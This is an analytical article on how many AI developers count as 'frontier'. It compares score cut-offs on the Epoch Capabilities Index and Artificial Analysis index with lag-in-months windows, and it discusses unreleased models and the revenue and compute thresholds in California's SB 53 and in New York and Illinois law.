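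A narrow cut-off also makes the count sensitive to release dates. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 earlier in November, OpenAI's best score was still 57, eight points behind. A 5-point rule would have dropped OpenAI and then readmitted it about a week later, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Leads used to last longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

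### How much a point is worth

A 5-point cut-off is as arbitrary as one of 4 or 7, and on the Artificial Analysis index the size of a point changes with each version. In the version 4.0 ranking from the end of May, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis published in June, they scored 55 and 43, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12 although neither model had changed. A rule that counts developers within 8 points of the leading model would have included Moonshot under version 4.0 but not under 4.1.

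The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model changed again, from 3 points to 12, when Artificial Analysis switched to version 5. A chart that mixed versions could therefore show open-weight developers suddenly falling behind when only the tests had changed.

ECI scores also change, though less. Grok 4 scored 145.77 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.43 in its May 2026 table. That 1.7-point revision is far larger than the 0.07 points by which xAI missed the 5-point cut-off.

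Epoch AI partly answers the objection about point size. It describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected test scores. If the trailing model scores 50% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, a leader 5 points ahead should score about 60%, and a leader 10 points ahead about 69%. With ARC-AGI's slope, those leaders should score about 74% and 89%. These figures show what the gap means in practice, but someone still has to decide whether a developer that scores 50% where the leader scores 74% is "near" the frontier. Converting the gap into months avoids arbitrary points but also requires a cut-off.

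### When tests become too easy

Saturated benchmarks make developers look closer together than they are. If every leading model scores 97% on a test, that test adds nothing to the measured gaps between them, and a rule based on distance from the leading model counts too many developers as frontier.

The ECI deals with this by keeping old tests for weaker models and using harder ones for the leaders. It still needs a steady supply of hard tests, because Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment. For Claude Fable 5.2, whose ECI is 174, the formula predicts 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. Both are above that range, although ARC-AGI clearly separated models with ECIs of 140 and 150.

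Artificial Analysis instead replaces the tests in its index. It dropped three older benchmarks in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in September. By November it had published nine versions of the index that year. Replacing tests keeps the leading models' scores distinguishable but makes scores from different dates hard to compare, so in October the company launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale.

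Harder tests are less reliable for ranking weak models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied version 4.1 of the index to models going back to 2023, and the early ones scored so low that their order was noisy. Solar Mini, a small model, ranked above several stronger ones, and yaroslavvb excluded it. Using today's index to count the frontier developers of 2023 would raise the same problem.

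A scale with a maximum of 100 also compresses scores near the top. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared models with scores on both indices and found that an S-shaped conversion between them had an average error 37% smaller than a straight line. On such a curve, going from 90 to 95 takes about three and a half times as much improvement as going from 60 to 65, so a fixed 5-point rule would become more lenient as scores rose.

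### Whose strengths the tests reward

Any index favours developers whose models are good at what it tests. scaling01 objects that the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in July 2026 gave 58% of its weight to coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability, and that index builders shouldn't set weights by hand.

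Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked differently on two indices, but a 5-point rule would have admitted Moonshot on either. In July, Kimi K3 had the third-highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, within 3 points of the leader, Claude Fable 5. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about 4.5 points behind Fable 5's 160. That score was below that of GPT-5.4 Pro from March, partly because Kimi K3 did badly on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark.

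The ECI doesn't use hand-set weights, but it still depends on which tests are included. If Epoch AI added ten more mathematics benchmarks, developers with strong mathematics models would probably score higher. A single number also can't show that two models of similar overall ability are good at different things.

Which model ranks first can depend on the tests, and a different leader would change the distance measured for every other developer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, despite finding Astra weak at software engineering.

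Public tests may favour developers of open-weight models. Epoch AI says these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, the ECI somewhat overrates models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. This may help explain the wider gap for open-weight models, but version 5 also replaced several tests, which could have contributed.

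A model's score can also depend on who grades its answers. AI models grade the business projects, which make up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index. The company uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards any one family of models. This helps less if all three judges favour the style of these large American developers over that of, say, Alibaba. The index is also mainly in English, so a developer gets little credit for a model that is unusually good in Chinese or Arabic.

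A cautious way to handle these biases is to require a developer to score close to the leader on two indices built in different ways. With a 5-point cut-off, three developers would have qualified in May 2026.

### How much computation a model may use

A model usually scores higher if it can reason for longer before it answers. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.0 without reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. The 4.4-point difference is almost as large as the strictest cut-off. GPT-5, however, scored lower at its high reasoning setting (148.5) than at its medium one (150.0), which may be noise. The May 2026 table gives each model one score for all its settings, so it no longer shows these differences.

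Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows. Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the tests, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 and cost less than 40% as much per task. A developer that can build a comparable model could therefore fall outside a narrow cut-off because it sells a cheaper service.

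Testing every model at its highest setting makes sense for finding out what a developer can achieve. For a study of competition, it might be better to compare models at the same cost per task, since most customers don't pay for the highest setting. The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), doesn't settle the problem. Epoch AI's accompanying article of the same title describes the method as "just an early attempt" and calls for tests that compare models under the same conditions.

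### Models without a score

A developer whose newest model has no score is ranked by an older model or left out. Epoch AI's May table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro without an ECI score, so DeepSeek is ranked by a model from December 2025, which is 12.9 points behind the leader. In June, V4-Pro scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Kimi K2.6. If V4-Pro would also have scored about the same as Kimi K2.6 on the ECI, DeepSeek was within 10 points of the leader in May, and the count of developers in that range should have been nine.

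xAI would have suffered in the same way if Epoch AI hadn't scored Grok 4.20. Its next-best model, Grok 4, was 11.9 points behind, so xAI would have missed the 10-point cut-off as well as the 8-point one. ByteDance, which has a model above 10^25 FLOP, appears in the table only with a video model that has no ECI.

Mistral's score is also out of date, because it is for Mistral Medium 3, a model from May 2025. For Mistral, the missing scores probably don't change the result, because Mistral Large 4 was also far behind on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026.

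These omissions mostly make the count too low. They can also make it too high, if the missing model is the leader.

### Stronger models that companies haven't released

The best model that outsiders can test may not be the best one that exists. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of its Glasswing project, without a general release, and its employees may have had access from 24 February. Epoch AI's table has no ECI score for the model. scaling01 estimated a score of about 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, by converting results from Anthropic's own version of the index.

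If Mythos Preview scored 161, it was the true leader in May, and Anthropic's position rises. The table below shows the May counts recalculated using that score and using the top of the interval.

| Cut-off | GPT-5.5 Pro leads (159.35) | Mythos Preview leads (161) | Mythos Preview leads (166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 points | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 points | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 15 points | 10 | 10 | 6 |

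At 161, Meta drops out of the 5-point group even though its own score hasn't changed. At 166, Anthropic is the only developer left.

An announced model may not be available. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60, but nobody could use it, so the best available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which put it 5 points behind Opus 4.8 and 9 points behind Fable 5.

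Safeguards can also lower the leader's measured score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the Artificial Analysis tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included those answers, so the score combines the two models' results. Outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

By November 2026, the gap between internal and public models may have been much larger. Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would widen the gap. The article gives no test scores,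 so it can't be used to identify a new leader for the count.

If the best unreleased model scores 6 points above the best public one, a developer with no stronger unreleased model of its own has to be within 4 points of the public leader to be within 10 of the true leader. A count based on public models includes too many developers if only Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models this strong, but it could be about right if Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are holding back equally strong ones.

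Customers can buy only released models, so a study of competition should measure distance from the best released model. A government that wants to know who can build the most dangerous systems needs to include internal models too, which would require test results from the companies.

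## Time behind the leading model

If a developer's best model only matches what the leader had six months ago, the developer is six months behind, regardless of the scale used to score the models. A definition based on this lag still needs a maximum, and two written definitions of frontier AI set it at a year.

### Two versions of a one-year rule

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on safety and security, defines a frontier model for membership purposes as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, covers general-purpose AI "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The two definitions differ in several ways that can change how many developers count as frontier, although the paper calls them similar.

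| | Frontier Model Forum | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | General-purpose models | General-purpose models and systems |
| What it has to match or beat | The best model widely deployed for at least 12 months | The state of the art of a year ago |
| Is a tie enough? | No, it must do better | Yes |
| Tests | Ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities | A broad set of general capability benchmarks |

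The deployment clause has the largest effect on how many developers count. Companies often announce a model months before customers can use it, and under the Forum's rule the 12 months start only once the model is in wide use. *Frontier AI Auditing* refers only to the state of the art, which could include a model that its developer has announced but not released.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 table. On 31 January 2026, the best model that had been available for a year was therefore o1, with an ECI of 142.8. Eight developers had a better model by then. If the year starts with the announcement, the model to match was o3, at 147.3, and only five developers did so. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would drop out. (This assumes that the version OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released.)

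The same difference will matter for Claude Mythos Preview, which never had a general release. If scaling01's estimate of 161 is right, Mythos Preview could raise the threshold starting in April 2027 under *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under the Forum's rule, it would have no effect until a year after Anthropic deployed it widely.

Counting systems as well as models could add companies that have never trained a large model from scratch. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example through further training or by adding tool use. A software company that builds a powerful coding agent on someone else's model might qualify. The Forum's definition covers only the model, so only whoever trained that model could qualify.

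The Forum's wording on tests is broader, so a general-purpose model with mediocre benchmark scores could qualify by doing unusually well on, say, an assessment of cyberattack skills. The same model would fall outside the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which acknowledges the problem and suggests that auditors could add separate thresholds for specific dangers. Neither definition names its tests or explains how to combine them, so two people applying the same rule could get different lists.

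The Forum deliberately made its definition broader than the current state of the art, to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work. Its original definition was much stricter. Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, described frontier models as exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that includes a model only if it surpasses all existing ones, and only until another model surpasses it.

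The Frontier Model Forum's membership list is not a count of frontier developers, even under the Forum's own definition. On its *Membership* page, the Forum asks for evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a company that only deploys them could join. Members must also have a record of safety work and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. A company with an excellent model could fail to meet these conditions or not want to join.

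*Frontier AI Auditing* focuses its audit proposals on models whose weights the developer keeps private, because open-weight models raise different problems of access and control. A list of companies to audit under the proposals would therefore be shorter than a list of companies that meet the paper's definition of a frontier developer.

### How to measure the lag

A developer's lag is the time since any other developer first had a model that scored at least as high as the developer's own best model.

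Meta's Muse Spark, for example, has an ECI of 155.11. The first models to reach that level were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, so Meta was two months behind that day. By 28 May, the date of Epoch AI's table, Meta was 3.7 months behind.

The calculation has to look at other developers' models because a leading model is always the first to reach its own score. If a developer's own models counted, OpenAI would have been more than a month behind itself on 28 May, because it had released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led from 19 February until GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it on 5 March, so Google was 2.8 months behind on 28 May. Counting from 19 February instead would give 3.2 months and exclude Google from a three-month window.

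The lag on release day shows how close a developer's latest model came to the leading model. The lag then grows by a month every month until the developer releases a better model, even if the leader releases nothing. A gap in points changes only when one of the two developers releases a better model or another developer takes the lead.

| Developer | Best model with a score | Release date | Date another developer reached that score | Lag on release day (months) | Lag on 28 May 2026 (months) |
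|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Not yet | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
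| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April 2026 | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2025 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 10 June 2025 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 7.8 | 20.5 |

The last four developers were all about eight months behind when they released these models. By 28 May their lags ranged from 9.7 to 20.5 months, almost entirely because some models were much older than others. For a developer like DeepSeek, whose newest model has no score, part of the measured lag is due to a delay in testing.

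### How many developers are within each window

A quicker way to count developers within a window is to look up the leading score at the start of the window and include every developer that has since matched it. The table applies this method to 28 May 2026.

| Window | Leading score at its start | Count | Developers added | Closest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 156.63 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2 | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic, by 0.45 points |
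| 6 months | 153.45 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5 | Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Moonshot, by 1.85 |
| 9 months | 150.00 (GPT-5) | 7 | Moonshot, Alibaba | Z.ai, by 0.06 |
| 12 months | 147.27 (o3) | 9 | Z.ai, MiniMax | DeepSeek, by 0.81 |

The counts could easily be too low, because three of the four closest misses are by less than a point, well within the size of Epoch AI's past revisions. They could also easily be too high, because Alibaba and MiniMax qualify by less than 0.2 points. No developer is between 3.7 and 6.3 months behind, so any window in that range gives the same five developers.

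Epoch AI's intervals for the scores give a rough idea of the possible error. If the leading score at the start of the window is exact, seven to ten developers are within 12 months, but two to nine are within six. As with the point cut-offs, these ranges are probably too wide. They still suggest that the 12-month count is more reliable, mainly because the large gap between DeepSeek and Mistral limits how far that count can rise.

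DeepSeek probably belongs in the one-year group. Its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model has not been scored, but it would need to score only 0.81 points higher than V3.2 for DeepSeek to qualify. Its Artificial Analysis result suggests that it would. Including DeepSeek would bring the count to ten.

A developer can also leave the group because a better model has reached a certain age. The one-year count rose from nine to ten when Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Eight days later, o3 had been out for a year, and the count fell back to nine because DeepSeek's V3.2 scored lower than o3. The count can therefore change within about a week even if no developer has become stronger or weaker.

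### How Meta and Mistral fell behind

One alternative is to compare models with a trend line instead of with actual releases. On an earlier version of the ECI with 37 benchmarks, the leading models had improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. Dividing a model's distance below the trend line by 1.25 gives its lag in months. A negative lag means the model was ahead of the trend. The table shows each developer's smallest and largest lags up to February 2026.

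| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
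| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Google and Anthropic each had their longest and shortest lags in the same month, because the lag peaks just before a release and is shortest just after it. Even OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the trend in September 2024, shortly before it released its first reasoning models. A three-month window would have excluded it then, although few people would have said it had left the frontier. The first six developers stayed within 12 months throughout, so a one-year window covers the normal wait between releases.

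xAI's largest lag partly reflects the choice of release date. Epoch AI's table dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, when developers could first build on it, but xAI had announced it on 17 February. Using the earlier date would have ended the wait almost two months sooner.

Meta and Mistral fell much further behind. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about five months behind the trend, but only about one month behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first model to reach its score. Meta's best score then rose by only about four points in nearly two years. Measured against actual releases, Llama 4 Maverick was 6.7 months behind when it came out in April 2025, and that lag had reached 18.8 months by 7 April 2026.

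The next day, Muse Spark cut Meta's lag to 2.0 months. Meta had been outside the one-year window since September 2025, and this release put it ahead of every Chinese developer in the table. Meta had presumably been improving for some time, but its measured lag could not fall until it released a model. A long lag is therefore weak evidence that a company with plenty of money and chips has left the frontier for good.

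Mistral's 20.5-month lag in May 2026 is based on a year-old model, but its low Artificial Analysis score in November suggests it really had fallen far behind. Mistral hasn't made a comeback like Meta's in any of these scores.

### Why estimates for open-weight models differ

Researchers have studied the lag of open-weight models more closely than that of individual developers. Their estimates vary with the method and tests they use. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

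The increase isn't clear evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The first average covers January 2023 to October 2025, and the second covers only January to May 2026. A three-month average over almost three years could include long periods when the lag was four months or more.

The 2026 figures also look inconsistent, because at 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take a little over six months to close, not four. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. For each day, it compares the best open-weight model with earlier leading models to find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better. Epoch AI treats the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the index's refits on random samples of results.

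This test shortens the measured lag, because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with an earlier leader even if it is probably a little worse. The 8-point gap isn't affected by this leniency, since it is the average difference between the best scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier leader, the lag rose from four months to six, which is close to the lag expected from an 8-point gap.

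The remaining mismatch arises because progress comes in uneven steps, so no single rate of points per month can convert every score gap into the correct lag. On 28 May 2026, Alibaba was 9.19 points behind the leader and Z.ai was 9.41 points behind. That 0.22-point difference put Z.ai two months further behind, because Alibaba's score was just above that of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Z.ai's was just below it. Meta and xAI had the same lag even though their scores differed by 0.83 points.

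Another method measures the time between the first closed model to reach a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model to reach it. It covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons, with score levels usually set five percentage points apart. For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same levels on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The size of a lag depends partly on whether developers have seen the tests.

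In 2026 this method gave a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. The difference fits Epoch AI's suspicion that developers tune open-weight models more heavily to public tests, though the developers of these models may also do less to keep test questions out of their training data. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since.

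The private results also have weaknesses. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a host's faulty setup can lower the scores. Some of the tests are not fully private. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped its models reach some levels early and made the lag look longer. Many models were never run on some of the tests, so the analysis relied on judgements about which comparisons were fair. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled some.

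If public tests make open-weight models look about four months closer to the leading model than they are, the May 2026 count of developers within a year of it is too high. Adding four months would put Moonshot 10.3 months behind, Z.ai 13.7 and MiniMax 15.6, which would cut the count from nine to seven. Four months is probably too large a correction, because the ECI already includes some private tests. Adding two months would remove only MiniMax.

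### A year is not a fixed distance

A one-year lag represents a larger capability gap when models improve quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that very few systems would be within a year of the state of the art if general capability scores rose more slowly, and that more systems would be if they rose faster. It therefore recommends making any rule based on such a threshold easy to change.

The table shows how large the effect can be. It compares a one-year window with a fixed cut-off of 10 points behind the leader, using Epoch AI's May 2026 scores throughout.

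| Date | Leading score | Leading score a year earlier | A year's progress in points | Developers within 12 months | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 128.91 | 125.96 | About 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 28 May 2025 | 147.27 | 128.91 | 18.4 | 9 | 6 |
| 28 May 2026 | 159.35 | 147.27 | 12.1 | 9 | 8 |

The one-year count rose from three to nine between May 2024 and May 2025, while the 10-point count fell from seven to six. In May 2024, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had matched the original GPT-4, which was still within about 3 points of the leader. A year later, the model to match was GPT-4o, which reasoning models had far outscored, so a developer could be 18 points behind the leader and still qualify. Microsoft qualified with Phi-4, a small model that took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

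The count of three is uncertain because Epoch AI's score for the original GPT-4 has a wide interval. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.80. If the original was also at that level, Meta and DeepSeek would have been within a year as well, for a total of five. The count would still have nearly doubled in the following year, even though the number of developers within 10 points did not increase.

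The one-year count was the same in 2025 and 2026, but a third of the group changed. DeepSeek, Mistral and Microsoft dropped out, and Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax joined.

The leading ECI score then started rising faster again. Claude Fable 5.2 had an ECI of 174 in November 2026, about 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which led at the end of November 2025. A developer needed only about 153.5 points to be within a year of the leader at the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had all passed that level by May, and Moonshot also passed it if scaling01's estimate of 155.5 for Kimi K3 is right. So at least six developers were probably within a year of the leader, even if some were nearly 20 points behind.

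The length of task a model can do gives a more practical measure of the lag. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

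The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon can often complete tasks that take a person several working days. At METR's rate, a developer a year behind would have a model with a time horizon of about 2.7 hours, or about a morning's work. A six-month lag would shorten the time horizon by a factor of about 3.2, and a three-month lag by a factor of about 1.8.

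If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the leading model's time horizon would be only about 3.3 times that of a model a year behind. At the current rate, a lag of just over six months produces the same gap. A rule meant to include developers whose models can do roughly comparable work would therefore need a window of about six months now, and a shorter one if progress accelerates further.

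## Company revenue, spending and computing capacity

A rule can also classify developers by how much they spend on AI, how much they earn or how many chips they use, instead of by their models. Some proposals use such a measure alone, and several US states combine one with a compute threshold.

### Research spending as the test

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative, and they suggest that lawmakers could count spending on compute alone. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

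They object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer could also run hundreds of such small models together, and a threshold for single models would not cover the combined system.

They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the lost computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation used to run it might count as training compute. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. States could treat these cases differently, and developers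 could choose whichever accounting kept them just below the threshold.

A spending rule avoids most of this, because failed runs cost money too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would also need fewer updates, since companies' budgets change more slowly than their models. But budgets have not been very stable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A fixed threshold of $1 billion would get easier to reach every year, much as 10^25 FLOP has.

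### The case against company-level thresholds

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable", because they would miss small companies such as DeepSeek and include very large companies from other industries.

The second half of that objection applies only weakly to the Carnegie proposal. Bommasani and colleagues warned about common measures of business size, such as head count, that don't reflect how the AI industry works. An oil company with huge revenue but a small AI budget would not meet a test based on AI research spending.

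The first half is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They reply that the companies with the most powerful models would still need their own rules, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest. That may be enough for a legislator, who can pass a second law, but a count of frontier developers is wrong if it leaves out the developer of a cheap model that nearly matches the leading ones.

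Bommasani and colleagues also consider monetary cost hard to compare between developers, and differences in what developers pay for computing support this view. Epoch AI estimates that Google, which designs many of its own chips, pays less than half as much for computing as a cloud customer using Nvidia chips.

Accounting rules can matter even more. xAI's Colossus data centre cost about $6 billion in 2024. If spending counts towards the $1 billion threshold when a company pays it, xAI was far above the threshold that year. If the test follows company accounts, which spread the cost of chips over several years, only about $300 million of that $6 billion counts for 2024. SpaceX reports AI research and development costs of $1.176 billion for the year, but this includes the social network X, so xAI alone could have been above or below the threshold.

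A developer could also split its research among several companies to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They expect such splits to be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier.

### California's two conditions

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, tests both the model and the company. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out three definitions:

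- A frontier model is a general-purpose "foundation model" whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started training one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

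A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. They had advised against using compute alone and suggested revenue as a way to exempt start-ups, although the description may seem odd given their view of company-level thresholds. The bill uses revenue only to remove companies from the "large" group, so high revenue can't bring in a company without a big enough model.

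The revenue condition probably excludes no developers at the moment. OpenAI and xAI, the two developers with published estimates above 10^26 FLOP, both have revenue well above $500 million when xAI's affiliates are included. Anthropic, Google and Meta, the most likely additions to that group, also have revenue well above $500 million.

The revenue condition could matter for a start-up with a lot of investment and few customers. Reflection AI, which develops its own models, has agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price per chip that Google pays SpaceX, that would rent the equivalent of about 46,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, these would perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. If Reflection AI trained a model with that much computation while its revenue was below $500 million, it would be a frontier developer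 but not a large one. Under the Carnegie wording, it would count as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion on research in a year. The SpaceX contract alone costs $1.8 billion a year.

California distinguishes between large and smaller frontier developers for only some duties. Both must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

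The compute condition excludes large companies with small models. Aramco has far more than $500 million in revenue, but its Metabrain model took only about a ninth of the required compute. If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept the revenue condition, Aramco, NVIDIA and Huawei would meet both conditions, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that the revenue is company-wide, so oil or chip sales count as much as AI sales. A laboratory can therefore count as "large" because it belongs to a conglomerate, even if an identical independent laboratory would not.

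The two conditions also cover different periods. A company that has ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer, but its revenue is reassessed each year. A fast-growing start-up could pass $500 million in revenue in March and not count as "large" until the following January.

California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes that keep them focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. The department can't change the definitions itself. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

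### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's original law was closer to the Carnegie proposal. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The law also covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned little would count as a large developer under the original law but not under the amended one.

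The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue conditions but no university exemption. Some private universities have revenue above $500 million, so one that trained a large enough model could count in Illinois when a similar university in New York would not. Both states limit their definitions to nongovernmental organisations, which excludes government laboratories.

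Both states also require large frontier developers to register and will publish a list of those that have. New York has opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If Anthropic, Google or Meta appears on a list, that will be good evidence that it has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company's absence will be harder to interpret, because the company might not meet the test, might not operate in the state, or might have failed to register.

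### How Epoch AI chooses companies

Epoch AI's dataset of AI companies uses no numerical threshold, and its documentation states that there are "currently no formal criteria for selection". Epoch AI prioritized both companies with models near the frontier and the most commercially significant companies. The first phase focuses on companies that train their own models as a core business. Epoch AI classifies Microsoft and Amazon as cloud companies and NVIDIA as a chip company, although all three also train models.

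Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of computing capacity for "five of the world's top frontier AI developers". The article does not explain why it covers only five. That number reflects the study's scope, so it is not evidence that only five frontier developers exist.

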